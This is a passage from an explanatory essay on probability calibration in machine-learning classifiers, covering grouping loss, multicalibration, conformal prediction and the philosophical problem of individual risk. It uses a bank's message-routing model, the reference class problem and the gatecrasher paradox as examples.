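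The true probabilities are unknown, but labelled cases give a lower bound on how much they vary. The method takes cases with similar scores and uses half of them to build a decision tree that divides cases into regions by their features. It then uses the other half to measure the model's accuracy in each region. If cases scored 0.7 divide into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01, and higher if the true probabilities also vary within a region.

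Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, testing them on pictures such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They also tested a text classifier on topics it had trained on and on topics it hadn't:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration loss before recalibration | Minimum grouping loss before | Minimum grouping loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
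| ConvNeXt Tiny, unusual pictures | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, unusual pictures | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Text classifier, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Text classifier, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration cut both image models' calibration loss to zero but barely changed their grouping loss. For ConvNeXt Tiny, the true probabilities typically differ from the recalibrated scores by well over ten percentage points. On ordinary photographs, the method found little or no grouping loss in any of the image models. The problem therefore seems to be worst when the incoming cases differ from the training data.

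A language model's answers can also have the same confidence score but different risks of error. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by how well it agreed with repeated answers to the same question. The scores looked well calibrated overall, but while calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was only about 0.002, so a small average doesn't rule out large errors for particular groups.

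The researchers in that study knew which groups to compare, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for groups that nobody has identified in advance. Their method learns to place inputs close together if the model's scores err in the same direction on them, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. They first tried it on simulated data with three clusters, where the scores were too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of the errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They then tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. For some combinations of model and benchmark, the scores were off by about the same amount across all inputs, while others had pronounced regions of overconfidence and underconfidence.

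### What the hidden spread costs

With the costs used earlier, £4 for a misrouted message and £0.60 for a check, the bank accepts every decision with a score above 0.85. It therefore accepts all 1,000 decisions in the two-type example, and the 100 errors cost £400. If it knew the types, it would accept the 800 simple messages and check the other 200, which would cost £32 for errors and £120 for checks. The total would be £152, a saving of £248.

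*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on this cost from the grouping loss, the calibrated score and the threshold. For the bank, the limits are £110 and £274, so the bank could tell that the score was losing it money before it knew which messages were responsible. A given grouping loss matters most when the score is close to the threshold, because more cases are then likely to have risks on the other side of it.

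They also compared nine ways of improving six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. None of the newer recalibration methods led to better decisions than isotonic regression, the simplest recalibration method. Retraining part of the model improved decisions more, as did training a second model on the inputs and the first model's scores. However, one version of the latter approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

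### Calibration within groups

A stricter definition of calibration can rule out the bank's problem. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes a scale of such definitions, each requiring

P(right | score = *s*, *A*) = *s*,

where *A* is some extra information about the case. If *A* is empty, this is ordinary calibration. If *A* is the case's group, it is calibration within groups, and if *A* is the entire input, it is the strong calibration described earlier, also called individual calibration.

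*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen family. The groups may overlap, so one message can belong to "two products", "written in Spanish" and "sent at night". The standard approach is to find a group and score level where the scores don't match the observed outcomes, correct the scores there, and repeat until no large gap remains. If "two products" is one of the bank's groups, the shared score of 0.90 has to split into about 0.99 and 0.54.

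Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors prove that a predictor can be calibrated within each group in any collection of large groups, while being only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. But someone has to choose the groups, and the system must be able to recognise them from the input. The guarantee also still covers only the average within each group. Messages that mention a mortgage and a card may be much harder than other messages about two products, even when both get a score of 0.54.

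The 2025 study of decisions included a simple correction of this kind, which replaces each score with the accuracy among cases with a similar score in the same region. It required much less computation than training a second model but improved decisions less.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage, a term also used for the share of decisions that a threshold accepts.

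Suppose the bank wants 90% coverage and has 999 labelled messages that the model didn't train on. For each one, it records the probability the model gave to the correct department, then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. Say the 900th is 0.12. For a new message, the set contains every department with a probability of at least 0.12. If the new message comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its correct department's probability is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among them. It therefore ranks in the top 900, and the set contains the correct department, at least 90% of the time. This works for any model, even a badly calibrated one, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

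The guarantee is marginal, which means it holds on average over all cases. A conditional guarantee would hold for each combination of features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges should be right 95% of the time. With a marginal guarantee, they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. For example, if 4% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are right for 99% of the others, they are still right for about 95% of all patients.

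Actual shortfalls can be much smaller. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tested a classifier on survey data and found that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the group. The most overconfident group, Hispanic people with a college education, was also among the three with the worst coverage, at 88.7%.

### Why no method can guarantee more without assumptions

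Earlier work had shown that no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage for every possible relation between features and outcomes. When features vary continuously, so that no two cases are exactly alike, such a guarantee requires prediction intervals that are infinitely wide on average for almost every case.

Barber and her co-authors asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that contains at least 10% of the patients. A crude way to get this is to widen the ranges until they are right for 99.5% of all patients. The ranges then fail for 0.5% of patients, and even if all of those patients fall in one subgroup with 10% of the total, its miss rate is only 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this, because a finite sample can't rule out a subgroup made up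 largely of patients for whom the ranges fail.

Useful ranges are easier to get for a limited family of groups. If the groups are a fixed list, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, the doctor can run conformal prediction separately in each one. For richer families, the limit depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases from which the family can pick out every possible subset. If each patient has *d* measurements and the groups are "everyone within some distance of a given point", the VC dimension is *d* + 1. With *n* labels, useful ranges are possible when the VC dimension is far below *n*. Once it reaches 2*n* + 2, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee again requires the crude solution. With 1,000 labels, this happens at 2,001 measurements per patient, and a medical image has many more pixels than that.

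Each case has only one outcome, so the bank cannot tell from a single correct decision whether the true probability of being correct was 0.99 or 0.54. It would need many identical messages to find out.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a version of this for forecasts of quantities such as a crime rate. Their theorem covers any test that uses finite data to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are right for individuals. However likely the forecaster is to pass, there is another possible world in which its forecasts are badly wrong for nearly every case and it is at least as likely to pass. In such a world, a hidden pattern might fix every outcome, as in the earlier example. A related result in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) is that, without assumptions, estimating the median outcome for cases with given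 features is as hard as predicting the outcomes themselves.

These theorems don't apply when cases repeat exactly. If the bank's customers filled in a form with three tick boxes, there would be only eight kinds of case, and the bank could count the errors for each. It also helps to make assumptions, such as assuming that similar messages carry similar risks. But Zhao and his co-authors point out that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of features grows.

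### Forecasts that are random on purpose

Zhao and colleagues avoided their own theorem by making the forecaster random. Their method predicts a probability distribution for a quantity, so it doesn't directly apply to whether a decision is right or wrong. Such a forecast is calibrated if the outcome falls below the predicted median half the time, below the predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on.

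Suppose a lender forecasts the creditworthiness of an applicant whose true value is 600. A fixed forecast with a median of 650 is too high every time the lender repeats it. The randomised forecaster first draws a number *r* between 0 and 1, and is trained to give a distribution that puts the true value at percentile *r*. With *r* = 0.3, for example, the true value should be at the 30th percentile. If the training succeeds, the median is too high half the time and too low half the time for this applicant, so no group can receive forecasts that are systematically off in one direction. One label per case is enough to check this, because the forecaster can draw many values of *r* for the same applicant.

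The main drawback is imprecision. When the outcome is uncertain, the forecast has to be very wide to place every likely value near percentile *r*. A forecaster can even satisfy the definition while ignoring the applicant. The researchers therefore also rewarded precise forecasts during training, and varied how much weight this got relative to individual calibration. On data about crime rates in American communities, giving individual calibration more weight nearly always improved calibration in the worst-off groups and made the forecasts less precise.

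They also simulated a bank deciding whom to approve for a financial product. When customers applied at random, the randomised forecasts earned the bank less than ordinary ones. The randomised forecasts did much better when unqualified customers applied only if they expected the bank to overrate them, because there was less systematic error to exploit. But an applicant who asked twice could get two different forecasts, and averaging many forecasts to remove the randomness also removes the individual calibration. The guarantee therefore comes partly from randomness the forecaster adds, and it doesn't reveal the applicant's actual risk.

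### Paying for wrong probabilities

A year later, Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, proposed compensating people for wrong probabilities. In their example, Alice is considering a medical product that is worth $10 to her if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4, but she can't tell whether 50% is right for her. So she proposes a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. With the bet, she gains $4 either way. The forecaster should accept, since the bet is fair if the chance is 50%. If the chance is actually 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average.

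In the two-type example, the bank would pay the model's vendor £0.40 for each right decision scored 0.90 and receive £3.60 for each wrong one. Each message then costs the bank £0.40, whether the decision is right or wrong. Over all 1,000 messages, the payments in each direction total £360 and cancel out, because the score is calibrated. But on the 200 messages about two products, the vendor pays £288 more than it receives. A customer of the vendor who noticed this pattern could make money by betting only on those messages.

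Zhao and Ermon present an algorithm that adjusts the forecaster's probabilities after each bet. They prove that the forecaster's average loss per bet shrinks towards zero over time, even against people who have more information. In a simulation with real flight-delay data, offering such bets increased both an airline's revenue and the total benefit to the airline and its passengers.

The scheme can't work for decisions that nobody ever checks, because both sides must learn the outcome of every bet. It also compensates for losses only with money. If the product has a 10% chance of working for Alice, she will probably end up with $4 and a product that didn't help her.

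### Can finer groups reach the individual?

One might object that the bank could keep dividing its messages, by number of products, then by language, then by length, until each group is practically a single case. The trouble is the number of labels. As calculated earlier, about 400 labels give an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points. If the bank wants this precision for every combination of yes/no features, it needs:

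| Yes/no features | Groups | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 800 |
| 5 | 32 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 410,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 420 million |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | about 3.4 trillion |

These figures are for a random sample that spreads evenly over the groups. Real groups differ in size, so covering the rare ones would take many more labels in total. With 33 features there are more groups than people alive, and the text of a message has far more than 33 features.

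Dividing the cases into groups with too few labels can make the scores worse. In a small example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), putting all cases in one group gives a grouping loss of 0.15 and no calibration loss. A finer division lowers the grouping loss to 0.12 but raises the calibration loss to 0.29, because the rates in tiny groups are mostly due to chance.

Multicalibration needs far fewer labels because it doesn't treat every combination separately. Twenty yes/no features give only 40 overlapping groups, two for each feature. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many labels in the worst case, compared with about four times for ordinary calibration, if the family of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks.

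The permitted error is also less strict than it sounds, because the definition multiplies each group's calibration error by the group's share of all cases. If the limit is 0.01, a group with 1% of the cases meets it no matter how wrong its scores are. Keeping the average error inside that group to 5 percentage points requires a limit of 0.0005, which in the worst case takes about 8,000 times as many labels. More labels still wouldn't settle which features should define the groups, which is known as the reference class problem. A single message is such a tiny share of all the messages customers might send that no limit above zero constrains its score.

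## What a probability means for a single decision

By the time anyone at the bank looks at a score of 0.90, the model has already sent the message to a department, and that department is either right or wrong, not 90% right. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives an example of the same puzzle. After American troops killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama called the raid "a 55/45 situation", because nobody had been sure that bin Laden was in the house. But bin Laden was either there or he wasn't, and there was no group of similar raids in which anyone could have counted how often the target was present.

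### Four accounts of probability

The simplest account is that a probability is a frequency in a group. A score of 0.90 then means that 90% of some set of similar decisions are right. Meteorologists likewise explain a 30% chance of rain as meaning that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. Anyone can check such a claim by counting, but strictly the number describes the group rather than any one case in it. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, thought it meaningless to speak of one person's probability of dying.

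Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a situation's tendency to produce a certain outcome. He called this tendency a propensity. A coin has a tendency to land heads, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill. This account applies to single cases, and it explains why frequencies are stable, since the same set-up has the same tendency every time. It fits finished decisions badly, because any tendency has already produced its result. Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity, except by counting frequencies.

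A third account treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If you believe to degree 0.90 that a decision is right, you would pay up to 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. You can have degrees of belief about settled facts too, because you can bet on anything you don't know. Degrees of belief should still obey the laws of probability. Someone who would pay 60p for a £1 ticket on "right" and 60p for a £1 ticket on "wrong" is certain to lose 20p. Beliefs that rule out such certain losses are called coherent.

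Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which involves choosing which facts about the situation to use and how to turn them into a number. Even casino odds depend on such choices, because the people who calculate them use only the symmetry of the dice or wheel. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than symmetry alone would allow, and used it successfully in casinos. Höltgen's account suits AI systems well because a decision model has a prediction method whether or not it has beliefs.

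### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many groups, and its probability can depend on which one you choose. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. John Venn had already described it in the nineteenth century with an invented example, in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should live there.

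The bank has the same problem. Suppose it has labels for 1,000 messages, 250 of each kind below, and finds these shares of right decisions:

| | One product | Two products | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Spanish | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 70% | 80% |

An English message about two products belongs to several groups. The rate is 90% among English messages, 70% among messages about two products, and 82% among messages with both features. If the bank kept dividing the messages into smaller groups, only this message would be left, and the rate would be either 0% or 100%.

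This is an obvious difficulty for the frequency account, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that its rivals face versions of it as well. Someone who thinks of 0.90 as a property of the situation has to decide which features belong to the situation. If they include everything, the probability may become 0 or 1, since a complete description of a coin toss might determine how the coin lands. Dawid sees no clear reason why the frequency should settle between 0 and 1 as one adds more facts about a person, and this would be hard to test because the group of people who match on every fact soon shrinks to one.

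*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) concludes that interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because one still has to know which facts should guide the belief. Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that connects degrees of belief with frequencies. If you think the order of a long series of outcomes is irrelevant, you must expect their frequency to settle at some value, and if you learned that value, you should adopt it as your probability for each outcome. But the theorem applies only while you know nothing that distinguishes the cases. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. To judge how likely Karl is to fail, you could use the rate at which he fails his other exams or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

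Höltgen doesn't consider it a real problem that different methods give different probabilities, and says one should choose a method that promises calibration on the cases one cares about. That is good advice for an operator, who cares about the whole stream of messages, but it is less help to a customer who wrote in English about two products and wants to know which probability applies to her message. A method that uses only language gives 0.90, a method that uses only products gives 0.70, and both are perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 messages.

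### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had chosen a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. She wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, although the risk is different for each woman. According to Dawid, the figure seems to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, the figure she was given as her own risk was the maximum for a large group.

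Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to interpret the number as her own risk. Höltgen thinks they were, as long as one remembers that the risk depends on a method. Her doctors described her as a woman with a certain mutation and presumably looked up the rate for such women. Doctors who also considered her family history might have got a different number, which would equally have been "her risk".

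Dawid is more reluctant. He agrees that frequencies among people like Jolie are extremely helpful, but he doesn't believe that objective individual risks exist. To assess a prisoner who is up for parole, he would consider everything he knew and state the odds at which he would bet on a violent offence. Others could then check whether his forecasts were calibrated over many prisoners. More detailed information makes calibration harder, so he suggests that the law might specify a few characteristics to use, although this would make the forecasts less precise.

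The two views are close in practice, since in both the probability depends on the information used and is tested only on groups. Neither gives Jolie much assurance about a choice she would make once. Höltgen admits one can't count on calibration to hold over a few grave decisions, though a method's good record still gives some reason to trust its next prediction. He suggests it may be sensible to be more risk-averse in such cases.

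Adding a margin of error to a probability doesn't make it more informative about one case. Psychologists who study the risk of violence tried to do this for an imagined card game, which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. They calculated that the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of 10,000 games, but gave a range of 12% to 99% for a single game. Dawid objects that the success rate in a single game can only be 0 or 100%, so no such range describes it usefully. The chance of winning is exactly 75%, and that number already expresses all the uncertainty about the next card.

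### When two accurate models disagree

The two methods for scoring the bank's messages, one based on language and the other on products, have the same Brier score, 0.150. Neither is more accurate or better calibrated overall, yet their probabilities differ by 0.20 on half of the messages. In lending, one model could similarly refuse a loan that an equally accurate model would grant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes a description of this as a "crisis of justifiability", because the applicant has grounds to question the decision.

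*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that a disagreement between two sets of scores can be used to reduce it. The language scores are clearly higher than the product scores only on English messages about two products. The language scores imply that 90% of these decisions are right, and the product scores imply 70%. In the labelled data, 82% are right. The product scores are further off, so the bank raises them to 0.82 for these messages. On Spanish messages about one product, the language scores are further off, and the bank raises them from 0.70 to 0.82. The two sets of scores now differ by at most 0.08, and both Brier scores have fallen to about 0.146.

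This works for any two models. Suppose they differ by more than *ε* on a share *α* of cases. Either the cases where the first model's scores are higher or those where the second model's are higher must make up at least *α*/2 of the total. In that group the models' average scores differ by more than *ε*, so at least one average is wrong by *ε*/2 or more. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least

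(*α*/2) × (*ε*/2)² = *αε*²/8.

A Brier score can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the models must agree on nearly all cases. Two people who accept the same data therefore can't both keep their models if the models disagree widely. The corrected models may be of a kind that neither person started with. In the bank's case, for example, the corrected language scores also depend on the number of products, because the corrections use the disagreement with the other model.

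*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on five datasets, on topics such as income, credit and reoffending. It counted predictions as disagreeing if they differed by more than 0.2. In all 4,517 runs, the procedure finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical maximum was at least 344, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero.

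But two methods can agree and both be wrong, as Roth and colleagues emphasise. Both of the bank's scoring methods give 0.90 to English messages about one product, though 98% of those decisions are right. Both give 0.70 to Spanish messages about two products, though only 58% of those decisions are right. The procedure skips these messages because the methods agree on them.

With more than two models, the result can also depend on the order of reconciliation. Behzad and colleagues found that on one income dataset the final model's squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* starts with the pairs of models that disagree most, which makes the order less arbitrary but doesn't guarantee that the final probabilities are true.

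The models may also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about 99% of other people. They reply that because such people are rare, an organisation can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't determine Kasey's probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) similarly concludes that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when one makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual.

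### Why a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated

Reconciliation assumes that people will change their probabilities when the data contradict them. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a theorem that makes such changes hard to justify for someone whose probabilities are coherent degrees of belief.

Each evening, a forecaster learns that day's weather and announces a probability of rain for the next day. If a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the forecaster expects the gap between the next day's outcome and the forecast to be zero on average, whatever has happened so far. Over a long enough run, the average of these gaps tends to zero, even if the weather on one day depends on the weather before. A coherent forecaster must therefore be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any endless series of days, each selected the evening before,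 such as all days with a forecast near 30%.

Real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature and considers the next day's maximum equally likely to be above or below it, and that for years 80% of days turn out warmer. Anyone else would advise naming higher temperatures. But each evening the forecaster already knew the record to date and still considered both outcomes equally likely. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the record is an extraordinary run of luck, like a fair coin landing heads 80% of the time. Changing a forecast because of the record would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information.

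Dawid thought this conflicted with Cromwell's rule, that one shouldn't give zero probability to something that could well happen. He wrote that it shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent set of beliefs could correct itself so well that miscalibration could never occur. Oakes (1985) proved that no such set exists.

Others saw less of a problem. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that nobody could have such a complete set of beliefs, because it would have to include a response to every possible future discovery. He added that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any one event.

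The theorem also applies only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, which the bank can't do. Without that feedback, a coherent forecaster can be certain that its forecasts will be miscalibrated, as with the 100 messages about a new card that are either all right or all wrong.

Dawid considered the conflict harmless for AI systems. People can use a statistical system tentatively, without regarding it as infallible, and change it when its predictions fail. The bank can recalibrate its model without contradicting itself, because the scores are not the bank's beliefs.

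### May the bank believe that a decision is right?

People don't only assign probabilities. They also simply believe things, and it is natural to think that the bank may believe a decision with a calibrated score of 0.99 is right. Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this leads to a paradox. His example was a large lottery with one winning ticket, but the bank's 500 decisions with that score work just as well. The paradox needs three premises:

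1. You may believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99.
2. If you may believe each of several things, you may believe all of them together.
3. You may not believe something and also believe its opposite.

The first premise allows the bank to believe that each decision is right, and the second allows it to believe that all 500 are right. But the bank expects about five errors, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The first premise therefore also allows the bank to believe that at least one decision is wrong, and the third forbids it to believe both this and that all 500 are right.

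Kyburg gave up the second premise. On his view, the bank may believe that each decision is right but not that all of them are. But one can then no longer freely combine beliefs in an argument, because every added belief brings another chance of error.

Another solution is to give up the first premise. Richard Jeffrey thought we could do without outright belief and work only with probabilities. Martin Smith keeps outright belief but denies that a high probability is enough to justify it. In his view, your evidence justifies a belief only if an error would need explaining. If your lottery ticket wins, nothing needs explaining, since some ticket had to win. Your evidence therefore doesn't justify believing beforehand that it will lose, however likely that is. Hardly anyone rejects the third premise.

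David Makinson described a related paradox in 1965. A writer has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. This seems reasonable, and Makinson thought the writer rational even though the beliefs can't all be true. The bank's equivalent is a clerk who reads all 500 messages, confirms every decision, and knows from experience that he gets about one in a hundred wrong.

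The preface paradox is harder for Smith than the lottery. A misread message does call for an explanation, so the clerk may believe each of his 500 judgments. Smith accepts the second premise, so the clerk may also believe that all 500 are correct, although the chance of this is below 1%. Kyburg's solution handles both paradoxes the same way, which seems a point in its favour.

The bank can avoid the contradiction in practice whichever solution is right. It can accept all 500 decisions without checking them and still set aside staff time for five errors. Both choices follow from the same probabilities and costs, and neither requires the bank to treat any decision as certain to be right.

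### The gatecrashers

L. Jonathan Cohen raised a similar question about courts in 1977. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, and the organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. In a civil case, the organiser normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. Yet it seems wrong to hold the spectator liable. By the same argument, the organiser could win against all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid. If only ten people paid, the probability rises to 99%, but many people still feel the evidence isn't good enough.

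An eyewitness who reported seeing the spectator climb the fence would be enough for most courts, even if such witnesses are right only 95% of the time. Judith Jarvis Thomson explained the difference in 1986 by arguing that a verdict needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the facts of the case. The spectator's climbing the fence presumably caused the witness to report it, but the count of unpaid seats has no such connection to what this spectator did. Smith also applies his test for belief here. A mistake by the witness would need an explanation, such as bad light or a grudge, whereas no explanation would be needed if the spectator were one of the ten who paid.

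Probabilists reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust eyewitnesses because they are usually right, and a DNA match because few other people would match. Demanding a special kind of evidence can also lead to more mistakes if that evidence is less accurate. In 1,000 verdicts, evidence that is right 95% of the time produces about 50 errors, while evidence that is right 99% of the time produces about ten.

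They also have other explanations for why the gatecrasher case seems unjust. The organiser may have failed to bring better evidence, such as ticket records, and a court may wonder why. Verdicts based on headcounts would weaken the incentive to pay, since spectators could lose in court whether or not they bought a ticket.

The probabilists are right that every kind of evidence involves frequencies, but the difference Thomson noticed remains. The witness's testimony depends on what the defendant did, while one more paid ticket would barely change the headcount. The argument about incentives implicitly relies on the same difference.

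A high score from an AI system can fall on either side of this line. Suppose an insurer's model gives a claim a 0.99 probability of fraud. If the score is high because the receipt shows signs of forgery, something the claimant did probably produced that evidence, and an innocent explanation would have to account for it. If the score is high because of the claimant's postcode and age, it resembles the headcount. The insurer can't tell these cases apart from calibration, since 99% of such claims may be fraudulent in both, so it would have to find out which features produced the score.

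### Which decisions the dispute affects

Despite this dispute, the bank can route messages by score and the insurer can use scores to estimate its losses, because these uses depend on totals and don't require anyone to claim that a particular decision is right. Using scores to choose which claims to investigate is also fairly safe, because investigators then look for evidence about the individual case. A patient like Jolie can also reasonably act on a group frequency, since she is deciding for herself and accusing nobody.

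The dispute matters most when an organisation blames or punishes someone, for example by refusing to pay a claim it considers fraudulent. Thomson and Smith hold that even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 doesn't justify this if it rests only on what similar people did. A probabilist could accept the score as sufficient if the harm from each kind of mistake justified it and better evidence wasn't easy to get. Loan and parole decisions fall in between. A lender who refuses an applicant is making a forecast, not accusing her of anything, but she is still denied the loan because of what other people with similar records did.
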